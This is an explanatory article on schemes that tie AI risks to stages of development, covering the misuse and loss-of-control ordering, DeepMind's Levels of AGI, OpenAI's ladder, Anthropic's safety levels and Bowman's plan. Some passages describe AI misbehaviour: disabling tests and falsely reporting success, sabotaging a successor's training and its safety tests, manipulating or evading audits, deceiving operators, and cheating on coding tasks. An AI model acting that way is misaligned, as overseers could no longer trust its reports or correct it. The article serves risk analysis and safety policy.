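# Stages of AI Development and the Threats Assigned to Each Stage

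## What a stage scheme is and which threats it sorts

A stage scheme divides AI progress, or the life of a single AI model, into ordered stages and assigns particular dangers to each. Researchers, AI companies and forecasters draw up such schemes mainly to decide which precautions to take and when. In a common two-stage version, the most capable AI systems are at first public, and the main threat is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. Later, the most capable systems run only inside the companies that built them, and the main threat is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them.

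In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, given to the US Senate in July 2023, Dario Amodei (2023), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used a version of this ordering to sort AI risks by date. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. Within two to three years, he expected AI systems to be so good at science and engineering that people could misuse them for large-scale destruction, above all in biology. He expected problems with controlling AI systems to come later, once they did more than converse with users and began to act on the world with some autonomy.

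The work of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, centres on a distinction Amodei did not make, between public and internal systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) examines what could happen when companies use their most advanced systems in-house for AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a later Apollo report, restates the forecast that companies would use their most capable systems internally first, and that those internal systems would pose the highest risk of loss of control.

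### Models, weights and agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that more than 100 independent experts published in February 2026, explains most of the technical vocabulary. A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer cannot recall it after release, and people can run it unmonitored.

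Safeguards are measures developers take against harmful use, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, running software to look for attempted abuse, or limiting access to vetted users. People who have the model's weights can remove these safeguards much more easily than people who use the model through a company's website.

An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, that let it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. For example, a chatbot counts as an agent if it fixes a program by opening the files, editing them and running the tests, rather than only explaining how to fix it.

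A public system is a model that customers or the general public can use, or whose weights they can download. An internal system runs only inside the company that develops it, whether in training, in testing or in use by staff. Internal deployment covers only the use of an internal system for practical work for the company, such as writing the code for the next model.

### Four kinds of threat

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, divides the threats themselves by who, if anyone, intends the harm, because a defence against a hostile person differs from a defence against a hostile machine. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work.

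Misuse, in their sense, occurs when a user instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker has it help attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for example by giving confident answers that stand up to human checking although it knows they are wrong. Mistakes are harms that the system causes without realising it, for example when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

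Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly, so misalignment in their sense does not require a system that plots. The word covers a bias that training has instilled like an instinct, and harm that the system makes no attempt to hide. The ordinary usage of "misalignment" is broader still and includes any case in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend.

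Shah and colleagues treat loss of control as part of misalignment, not as a separate kind of threat. The two are still worth distinguishing, because a misaligned model with no access to anything important may do little damage. A cyberattack counts as misuse if a person ordered it and as misalignment if an agent carried it out against its developer's intent. The four kinds of threat can also overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its weights.

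The Google DeepMind researchers concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They argue that ordinary safety engineering should handle most mistakes, and that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions that no developer can supply alone. The two-stage picture is just as selective, with less justification. It has no place for an accidental power cut, or for the disruption of labour markets, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* files under "systemic risks". The report's other two categories are malicious use and malfunctions, and it counts loss of control as a malfunction, along with invented facts and faulty code.

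In a talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that drew on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposed abandoning the main distinction, between misuse and misalignment. He offered this as a provocation, having noticed that the other speakers at the event disagreed about how many types of AI risk there are but all included these two. The distinction is still somewhat useful for stage schemes because the two threats need different safeguards. For example, training a model to refuse criminals' requests does not prevent harm that no user asked for.

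### Why misuse would come first

The argument for the order of the two stages is based on what each threat requires. A person who wants to do harm already has a motive and a target and can carry out the physical steps, so the model only has to supply the missing expertise. A moderately capable model may be enough, provided it has so many users that a few are malicious.

Biology was Amodei's main example. In a six-month study with biosecurity experts, Anthropic found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps in producing a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated that models two to three years later might fill in all of them. That window opened in mid-2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices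 make biological or chemical weapons. This fits the forecast only loosely, because the developers had failed to rule out the danger rather than confirmed it, and it remains hard to say how far the difficulty of getting materials still holds people back. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer, since criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

Loss of control requires a more capable system, because no human accomplice makes up for what the system cannot do. It would have to complete long tasks by itself, evade any monitoring, and have access to something important. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* explains why this risk grows with capability. More capable models are more likely to do much of their reasoning in a form that people cannot read, so serious misalignment is more likely to develop and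 go unnoticed. People also give better models more work and wider permissions, and check them less. Finally, undermining human control is difficult, so only a very capable system could succeed at it.

The post gives rough estimates of this for a company that makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. AI that makes AI research and development three times faster would carry a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure is about 5% at ten times faster, and 25% for AI just capable enough to automate the research fully. These are guesses by one author, who calls them very uncertain, so the individual values are not reliable. But the estimated risk grows a hundredfold between the threefold speed-up and full automation, and an increase anywhere near that large would explain why people who take loss of control seriously still place most of the risk in a later stage.

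The danger arises inside companies because their internal models often have access that an ordinary customer's chatbot lacks. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that internal models can often reach the systems that train new models, the tests that check them for safety, the company's code and the weights themselves. Pistillo and colleagues argue that an agent with this access could tamper with its successor's training to make it misaligned too, and could sabotage the tests that would reveal the misalignment. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, made the general case in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model can be a threat before its release.

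Whether loss of control has already begun depends partly on how it is defined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for situations with no clear path to regaining control, and its experts judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. Pistillo and colleagues recognise degrees of loss of control. They write that 2026 brought the first series of real "bounded" incidents, which could do great damage but which people can still contain, and that all of them originated in internal deployment. The two judgements are compatible because the second came most of a year later and uses a much lower threshold for loss of control.

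### Capability, access and automation

The two-stage picture involves three separate quantities, and a scheme can order its stages by any of them. The first is capability, or what a model can do. The second is access, which ranges from a few employees, through selected partners and paying customers, to anyone who downloads the weights. The third is the automation of AI research, or the extent to which AI systems do the work of making better AI systems.

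Automation has its own six-level scale, from AL0, where AI has no part in the research, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues also split automation by function. They interpret what companies have published as showing that agents now carry out nearly all research work, such as writing code, and do much of the reviewing. They find decision-making the least automated, with people still setting the broad direction and approving the consequential steps. But this too is changing quickly by Anthropic's own estimate, with the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rising from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

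Capability, access and automation need not rise together. An open-weight model that trails the best systems has modest capability, but anyone can download it, so it raises much more concern about misuse than about loss of control. A company might also keep an extremely capable model away from its training code. Automation would then be low, and the model would lack the insider's position that the argument about tampering with successors depends on.

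In the two-stage picture, capability and automation rise while access falls. The fall in access is the least certain of these changes. Delaney and colleagues expect it because a company whose model greatly speeds up AI research may hesitate to release it, since doing so would help competitors. Their examples show no consistent trend, though. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it in 2023. For GPT-5, in 2025, the known period of outside testing was only three weeks, although internal use may have lasted longer. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

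Narrower access does not eliminate misuse, because employees can still use a model to cause harm, sometimes in a version without the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues treat this insider threat as one of the two main dangers of internal systems, alongside misbehaviour by the AI itself. Far fewer people can misuse an internal model than a public one, but the model they have access to is more powerful.

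### Stages of the field and stages of one model

The word "stage" is also ambiguous between a period in the history of the field and a phase in the life of one model, and the order of internal and external use depends on which is meant. Internal systems come late in the two-stage picture, which describes the field, but every model is internal before it is public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists six stages in a model's life: collecting data, pre-training on that data, post-training to refine the result, building the model into a usable system, deployment, and monitoring afterwards. It counts both internal and external use as deployment, so its list does not separate the two settings that the two-stage picture distinguishes.

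Stephen Clare (2024), in *My model of how different AI risks fit together*, an essay from his newsletter Unfolding Atlas, matched threats to three steps in the life of a model. Training brings the risk of misalignment, because the model may end up with aims that nobody intended. Even if the model reliably does what people want, deployment brings misuse, because some people want terrible things. The last step is diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy and the military. Even if society copes with misuse, diffusion brings systemic risks, such as wars fought too fast for anyone to step in. Competition between companies and between states makes problems more likely at every step.

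Clare's scheme therefore puts misalignment before misuse, the reverse of the two-stage picture. But the two schemes address different questions, and Clare allows for the two-stage order as well. He warns that the risks will almost certainly not arrive in his sequence, and that catastrophic misuse could come before catastrophic misalignment if less powerful systems are already useful to people with bad intentions. He also uses "loss of control" differently from Shah and colleagues. They put it under misalignment, while he lists it under diffusion and means by it that people gradually hand industries and institutions over to AI systems that are too fast to supervise.

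GPT-4 had an internal phase and then a public one, and so did GPT-5. The amount of danger in each phase may change from one generation to the next. A 2023 model could do little harm inside the company that built it, so most of the concern was about its public phase. If a later model does much of its developer's research, more of the concern shifts to the months before release. On this reading, the two-stage picture describes a shift in when a model is dangerous, and it does not require companies to stop releasing their best systems.

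The difference affects policy. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the notes blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that an AI system used inside a company helps to build a more capable successor. Any takeover might happen only after the successor's public release, but the system that did the research would already have determined the successor's goals. Withholding a model from the public while still using it internally therefore leaves this danger in place, and it also widens the gap between what the company has and what outsiders can study. The post says that delay reduces misuse in the near term but that its medium-term effect is uncertain. It tentatively recommends against delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

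## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI and the risks listed for each level of autonomy

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels for rating AI systems by what they can do and, separately, by how much autonomy people give them. They wanted a common language for comparing models and discussing their risks, like the one that the standard levels of driving automation provide for self-driving cars.

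"Levels of AGI" reviews nine existing definitions of AGI and concludes that a useful definition should include intermediate steps as well as an endpoint, so that researchers can attach tests and risks to each step. It also concludes that the definition should cover what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. For example, a model that could do an accountant's job would count as having that ability even if the law forbade its use.

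### The grid of performance and generality

The grid rates a system's capability in two ways. One is generality, the range of tasks the system can handle. A system is either narrow, meaning it handles one clearly defined task or set of tasks, or general, meaning it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

The performance scale compares a system with people and has six levels. Level 0 is software without AI, such as a calculator program. An Emerging system (Level 1) is about as good as an unskilled human or somewhat better. A Competent system (Level 2) matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system (Level 3) the 90th and an Exceptional system (Level 4) the 99th. A Superhuman system (Level 5) outperforms everyone, and a general system at this level is a superintelligence. The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill,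 so a Competent writer of English has to match the median adult who is fluent in English.

A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most tasks, so a few outstanding abilities do not raise its rating. In September 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI because they were Competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. It rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman, but only as a narrow system. No general system had reached Level 2 (Competent). These ratings are now only of historical interest. The paper called them approximate because there was no standard test to base them on. It did not propose one, and left open which tasks a test should include and how many a system would have to pass.

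### The autonomy scale and its risks

A second scale in "Levels of AGI" describes how people and an AI system divide the work. For each level of autonomy, the paper lists the capability likely to make it workable and examples of the risks that level introduces.

| Level of autonomy | Division of work | Capability likely to make it workable | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None | Existing risks only |
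| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts of it | Competent narrow AI | De-skilling; disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Anthropomorphisation; rapid societal change |
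| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI | Societal-scale ennui; mass labour displacement; decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment; concentration of power |

"Levels of AGI" lists the risks as short phrases, mostly without reasons, but many of them follow from how the work is divided between the person and the AI. The scale includes Level 0, where no AI is used, because people may have good reasons to do without it, for example in a school exam. At Level 1, someone who always relies on a grammar checker may lose the ability to spot errors unaided, and a translation app may take work from translators.

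At Level 2, a person who asks for a summary because they have no time to read the documents would find it hard to notice a mistake in it. *Levels of AGI* also counts recommender systems, which choose what people watch and read, as consultants. That is probably why radicalisation and manipulation are among the risks at this level, since such a system could feed someone increasingly extreme material.

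Level 3 includes socialising with AI-generated personalities. People may treat these as human and form one-sided attachments to them. At Level 4 the AI leads the work, as when scientists use it to make discoveries. Many people may lose their jobs, and some may lose their sense of purpose or their belief that human abilities are special.

Misalignment appears at Level 5, the highest level of autonomy, for two reasons. At the lower levels, a person calls on the system, works alongside it or guides it, and so has regular chances to notice that it is pursuing the wrong aim. At Level 5 nobody has to be watching, so much more depends on the system's aims. The table also pairs full autonomy with very high capability, and "Levels of AGI" gives the example of an extreme risk in which an AI outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks and deceives them to achieve a badly specified goal.

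*Levels of AGI* says less about concentration of power. It comes closest to explaining this risk when it notes that the first country to achieve superintelligence might gain a large geopolitical or military advantage. Another likely reason for the risk is that a government or company normally needs many people to carry out its plans, and those people can refuse. Fully autonomous AI would remove much of that check.

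"Levels of AGI" lists misalignment as a risk of Level 5, the top row. It also says that its definition of Level 5 implies an AI that can act in an aligned way without continuous oversight and that knows when to consult people. This definition presupposes that someone has largely solved misalignment, which is in tension with listing it as a risk.

### Capability and choice

Morris and colleagues say that capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy but does not determine it. Designers and users may choose to give a system less autonomy than it could manage. For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people may need to drive by hand when they are learning or when a car's sensors fail in extreme weather. Risk therefore depends on both the system's capability and how people use it.

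For example, suppose a programmer at a software company uses a chat window to describe a fault in an online shop's payment page to a general model. The model suggests a correction, and the programmer decides whether to use it. This is Level 2, for which the table lists over-trust, radicalisation and targeted manipulation. Over-trust is the relevant risk here, because after fifty good suggestions the programmer may paste in the next one without noticing that it exposes customers' card details. The other two risks would matter more if the same assistant were discussing politics.

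The company also gives the model control of a computer and tells it to clear every reported fault overnight, publishing its corrections without waiting for approval. This is Level 5, for which the table lists the risks of misalignment and concentration of power. Suppose the agent cannot get its code to pass some tests, so it disables them and reports success. This is misalignment because nobody intended the agent to use those means, and nobody will notice before morning. One coding agent does not concentrate much power, but a company that replaced most of its engineers with such agents would no longer depend on the engineers' consent.

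The model is the same in both cases, so rating only its capability would miss the difference. But the example also shows a weakness in the table. If the programmer guided the agent and checked its corrections before publication, the arrangement would be Level 4, where the listed risks are ennui, mass labour displacement and the decline of human exceptionalism. Yet an agent that switches off tests is just as misaligned when someone checks its work. The table is therefore a better guide to where each risk becomes prominent than to where it begins.

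*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) supports this more gradual reading. It concludes that several risks, including inaccuracy, breaches of privacy and security, and loss of control, grow as agents become more autonomous. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) places the main risk in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

Another difficulty is that people can try a level of autonomy before it is "unlocked", because the term only describes when they are forecast to be able to use it successfully. By July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, developers were already running agents with little supervision, although people still disputed whether any model was AGI. Shane Legg, a co-author of the levels and a co-founder of DeepMind, thought that none was. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026)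 that he rejected claims that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

If Legg is right, people began to use highly autonomous agents well before Exceptional AGI, the level that the table pairs with full autonomy. "Levels of AGI" partly accounts for this, because it predicts that general systems will be uneven and says that particular strengths might unlock higher autonomy for particular tasks. Programming is an obvious candidate, but an agent can be good enough at programming to be useful unattended and still lack the judgement to know when to stop and ask.

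### OpenAI's five-level ladder

OpenAI had its own scale by 2024, and it has a single sequence of levels. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them from an internal document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

1. Chatbots, which can converse.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation.

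The news site PYMNTS reported that OpenAI showed the scale to its employees on 9 July 2024 and placed itself at the first level, approaching the second. On this scale, agents would be able to act on a user's behalf for several days. The news site ForkLog reported that the company might adjust the levels over time.

No level on OpenAI's scale is called AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked why AGI was missing, since OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. The top level, AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, seems to exceed most definitions of AGI, because no single person can do that much.

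OpenAI's ladder ranks capability, but it also includes some autonomy, which Morris and colleagues treat separately. "Reasoners" describes how well a system performs, while "Agents" describes what people let it do. A model that has reached the third level stays there even when a customer only chats with it, so the ladder does not distinguish between the two uses in the software company. The reported definitions roughly indicate how far OpenAI thinks it has come, but they list no threats for the levels and give no guidance on which precautions to take.

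### Misuse and access

Google DeepMind's autonomy table has no separate row for misuse. The closest entry is targeted manipulation, which a person may order, but the table omits cyberattacks and weapons. The surrounding text links misuse to capability. According to "Levels of AGI", risks from narrow systems and from levels below Expert AGI are likely to come more from human actions. Expert AGI brings economic disruption, though it should also make botched tasks less common. Many of the most extreme risks are most likely to emerge at Exceptional AGI and superintelligence.

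This is close to the two-stage picture, but "misuse" in "Levels of AGI" can be accidental as well as malicious. The paper also does not explain what happens to misuse at the higher levels. A more capable model would also be more useful to criminals, so misuse could grow even as its share of the total danger shrinks.

A single rating does not show the abilities that matter most for misuse. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. They lean towards testing for dangerous abilities in isolated settings, but note that a public test could help malicious actors improve a model at those tasks.

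Neither scale distinguishes public systems from internal ones. *Levels of AGI* comes closest when it says that no "public systems" had reached Competent AGI, which leaves open whether any internal systems had. The grid can classify unreleased models because it rates potential, not deployment. But the autonomy scale puts an unattended agent that repairs an online shop at Level 5, along with one that repairs the code for training its own successor, although only the second could tamper with the successor. It also gives a chatbot with ten vetted users the same list of risks as one that anyone can download, although the number of users greatly affects misuse.

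These omissions limit the table's usefulness to a developer deciding whether to release a model or keep it in-house. They do not refute the scheme, because "Levels of AGI" presents the risks as examples and calls for a more complete analysis of each level.

### Criticism and later versions

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), credit the grid with allowing a more nuanced discussion of what AI systems can do. But they object to treating generality as all or nothing, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents. They propose five degrees of generality instead, based on the range of tasks an agent has mastered. The problem also affects the risk table, because an agent that handles software and email but little else is neither clearly narrow nor clearly general, so it is unclear which level of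 autonomy it should unlock.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a method for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves. It cites the Google DeepMind levels but uses a different autonomy scale, by Feng and colleagues, which runs from a user who directs every action to one who can only watch. The framework calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises, so there is no need to decide at which level misalignment begins.

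The later version of the 2023 paper, *Position*, renames Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but lists the same risks for each level of autonomy. The new name came from Shah and colleagues, who include Legg and Allan Dafoe, both co-authors of the levels. They used Exceptional AGI to set the scope of their safety plan and left the novel risks of superintelligence for future work. They used their own four kinds of threat instead of the autonomy table.

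In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris, Dafoe and Legg, call the levels a "first step" and propose the test that the levels lack. They would measure ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compare the scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so the same model could score differently as a chat assistant and as an agent.

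The main text of this newer framework has no autonomy scale and no list of risks. It covers what a system can do and leaves what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, to other research. A high score for planning would therefore not show whether a system might use that ability against its operators.

The levels also do not specify what a developer must do when a model reaches one of them. Morris and colleagues suggested connecting the levels to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published at about the same time, which sets out safeguards for each level of danger.

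## Anthropic's safety levels and Sam Bowman's three-period plan

Anthropic published its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to settle in advance what it must do as its models become more dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version defined levels of capability and the protections that each would require. Anthropic called these protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

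An ASL is a standard of protection, and a capability threshold is the ability that makes the standard necessary. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that "ASL" originally referred to models as well as safeguards, and that the company limited it to safeguards in October 2024. This let Anthropic match protections to particular abilities. For example, a model that knows a great deal about viruses but cannot work unsupervised could need stronger filters on biology without needing stronger defences against sabotage.

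ASL-3 has a security standard, which protects the model's weights from theft, and a deployment standard, which protects against misuse by users. For deployment, Anthropic planned four layers in 2024: controls on who gets which version of the model, classifiers (AI models that screen requests and answers in real time), slower monitoring of past conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards). General access also required intensive testing against attacks. Internal use required only access controls and monitoring.

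### The threats behind ASL-3 and ASL-4

ASL-3 mainly addresses the threat of misuse. A model reaches its CBRN-3 threshold, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, if it can significantly help someone with basic scientific training make or obtain such a weapon.

In 2023, Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 because it was too far from the systems of the time, according to an explanation from the company quoted by the blogger dave-engineer (2025). By spring 2025, Anthropic had set further capability thresholds that would require more than ASL-3. CBRN-4 again concerned weapons, but with a state as the user. A model would reach it if it could raise a second-tier bioweapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

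In a May 2025 revision, Anthropic said its concern with CBRN-3 was that large numbers of people would get unguarded access to a model, more probably through a jailbreak that works on almost any request than through theft of the weights. With AI R&D-4, its concern was that an AI system already inside the company would sabotage the work there. This is close to the two-stage picture, except that CBRN-4 keeps misuse among the threats at the higher level.

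Anthropic at first expected a form of loss of control to matter sooner. Its 2023 policy included a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability of an AI system to copy itself and keep running without help. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint that prompts further tests, because it had concluded that the level of ability it first had in mind did not warrant ASL-3.

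Anthropic first used ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. The tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) included long virology problems, attempts to get past the screening of DNA orders, and trials of how much the model helped people trying to acquire a bioweapon. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help ASL-3 is meant to guard against, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

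It soon became hard to rule out that models had reached the higher thresholds too. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.5 at ASL-3 in November 2025, a decision the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz called non-trivial in *Claude Opus 4.5*. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4 either, but admitted that such judgements were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on whether a model was just above or below the threshold.

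### Bowman's three periods

Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, fitted the safety levels into a longer plan in *The Checklist* (September 2024). He presented it as his own view, not a company commitment, although it drew on internal discussions. The plan centres on "transformative AI", meaning AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research. He assumed that such AI, if possible at all, would probably arrive this decade, and that substantially superhuman systems might follow within months or a few years.

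The first period, preparation, lasts until Anthropic's best models become transformative. Until then, they are at ASL-2, ASL-3 or perhaps early ASL-4, and the most serious threats have not fully arrived. The threats to prepare for include people who steal the weights and disable the safeguards, users who want help with weapons, and models that take harmful actions on their own. Bowman placed most of the work in this period.

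Bowman thinks Anthropic's top priority is perhaps to stay close to the frontier, because safety researchers need access to the strongest models. Anthropic must also learn to train trustworthy agents for long, open-ended tasks, and surround them with safeguards that would hold even if the agents tried to do serious harm. It must protect the weights against all but the most sophisticated state attackers, prepare for a possible pause, and learn to write safety cases, which are reports that argue from evidence that a system is safe in given circumstances. Bowman also proposed a test for the policy. If a rival adopted it and put someone who dismissed AGI dangers in charge, outsiders should still be able to expect safe behaviour, or at least a failure that everyone could see.

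Under Bowman's plan, unlike in the two-stage picture, the public gets access to the best systems. He thought Anthropic would be in a very delicate situation if it aligned only a research assistant for in-house use under close expert supervision. He wanted methods that would allow a wide release, so that other people could benefit from the systems and Anthropic could stay in business.

In the second period, which Bowman called "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", the best models begin to count as transformative but are not yet dramatically superhuman in most fields. They are firmly at ASL-4, which Bowman associated with near-human autonomy and with misuse that could plausibly be catastrophic. AI greatly speeds up research on both capabilities and safety, and people can still roughly follow what it does. The main task is to work out how to align a substantially superhuman system before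 one exists. Bowman wanted a complete solution, or an almost equally difficult substitute such as corrigibility, meaning that the system accepts correction by people.

The weights are by now so valuable that the most advanced states may make stealing them a priority. Anthropic therefore needs ASL-5 security, possibly including computers with no connection to outside networks. The models can also plan without writing down their reasoning, so they may manipulate any test they recognise as one. Testing has to become fast and largely automatic, because every notable advance may require new tests. If Anthropic is very confident in its safeguards, it should release the systems widely. If it is less confident, it can still offer them to vetted partners or under strict monitoring.

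Bowman warned that this second period would probably begin gradually but might end abruptly. AI-assisted research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Anthropic's staff would then face the problems of ASL-5 while still working on those of ASL-4. The company would therefore need to be more prepared for the third period than might seem natural at the time.

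In the third period, the best models are broadly superhuman and need ASL-5 protections. They act too fast for people to keep up, in ways people struggle to understand, and in settings where mistakes can do great harm. Bowman gave no checklist for this period because he hoped none would be necessary. He thought that if the main safety problems were still unsolved, people would be unlikely to recover from a major error. Anthropic's remaining task would be to help give the most important decisions to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them.

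The scheme does not assign one dominant threat to each period. Bowman called it a recurring open question how much of the risk at ASL-3 and ASL-4 comes from direct misuse, misalignment, or indirect routes such as dual-use research. Anthropic's May 2025 revision later linked misuse to one threshold and sabotage to another, but did not settle which contributes more risk.

Bowman also admitted that the plan assumes risk and capability rise together fairly predictably, with the first transformative models bringing ASL-4 risks and the first substantially superhuman ones bringing ASL-5 risks. An ASL describes the protection a model warrants, so nothing guarantees this match, and Bowman took his list of goals more seriously than the division into periods. Anthropic gave a reason to doubt the assumption in March 2025, when it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level one level ahead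 because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". If dangerous abilities arrive separately, a model might need ASL-4 protection against weapons-makers well before it could replace a researcher, or the reverse.

### Objections to having AI do the homework

Mowshowitz compared the plan to that of the Underpants Gnomes, cartoon characters whose business plan goes from a first step to a question mark and then to profit. In Bowman's plan, the question mark is the second period, when AI systems do the safety research. Mowshowitz added that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, constantly warns against exactly this plan. One difficulty is that the plan is circular, because an AI system has to be very capable to solve alignment, and people can rely on its solution only if they already have reason to trust the system.

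Mowshowitz also doubted that any safeguards could contain a sufficiently capable system and still leave it useful. He agreed that the world would be vastly better off if Anthropic carried out the checklist, but he saw no explanation of how the company would do the hardest tasks or why completing the list would be enough.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site that carried the essay, accepted a large role for AI systems but wanted to stop making them smarter much earlier. The commenter would build systems about as good as top human experts and trustworthy enough for people to defer to them even on questions people cannot check. Developers would then wait, perhaps five years or more, before building anything far more intelligent. Bowman's plan has no such stopping point. Another participant doubted that the US government could enforce a worldwide halt, and without one the next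 developer to catch up could go further.

The commenter who advocated delay also questioned whether the second period could exist as Bowman described it. Bowman supposed that AI could replace AI researchers before an intelligence explosion began, but the commenter argued that such AI should speed up the field more than tenfold. If the commenter is right, the abrupt ending is likely and not just a risk, and there may be little time for homework. Bowman's security timetable would also be too late, because he scheduled defences against the strongest state attackers for the second period, whereas the commenter wanted them in place once AI speeds up research more than fivefold.

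Bowman's later essay, *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), offers a partial reply. He concedes that the outlook would be poor if automated researchers were misaligned and sabotaged the work. He also thinks it unlikely that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt will succeed. He proposes catching and fixing misalignment without that understanding, much as the bumpers in a bowling alley keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter.

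Developers would train a model and audit it with perhaps half a dozen largely independent methods. Some methods would examine the model's internal workings, while others would try to provoke bad behaviour. If a warning sign appeared, the developers would look for its cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They would continue monitoring the model after release. Bowman hypothesizes that the warning signs would probably stop after fairly few attempts, and that the resulting model would very probably be aligned. In a small early example, tests of unfinished versions of Claude 3.7 showed that it was cheating on coding tasks, and Anthropic partly corrected this by adjusting the training.

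This would give people grounds to trust AI researchers without relying on what those researchers report about themselves. But Bowman pointed out that each round of correction favours models that pass the audits, including any that pass by evading them. With a full set of excellent methods, the developers might run thousands of rounds before this mattered, but with only two or three methods, a handful of rounds could be too many. He also noted that systems far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find evasions that no human tester would think of. For those systems, he again relied on help from earlier, human-level AI researchers. The bumpers therefore better address how Anthropic could enter the second period safely than how it could leave it.

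### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations if other developers don't.

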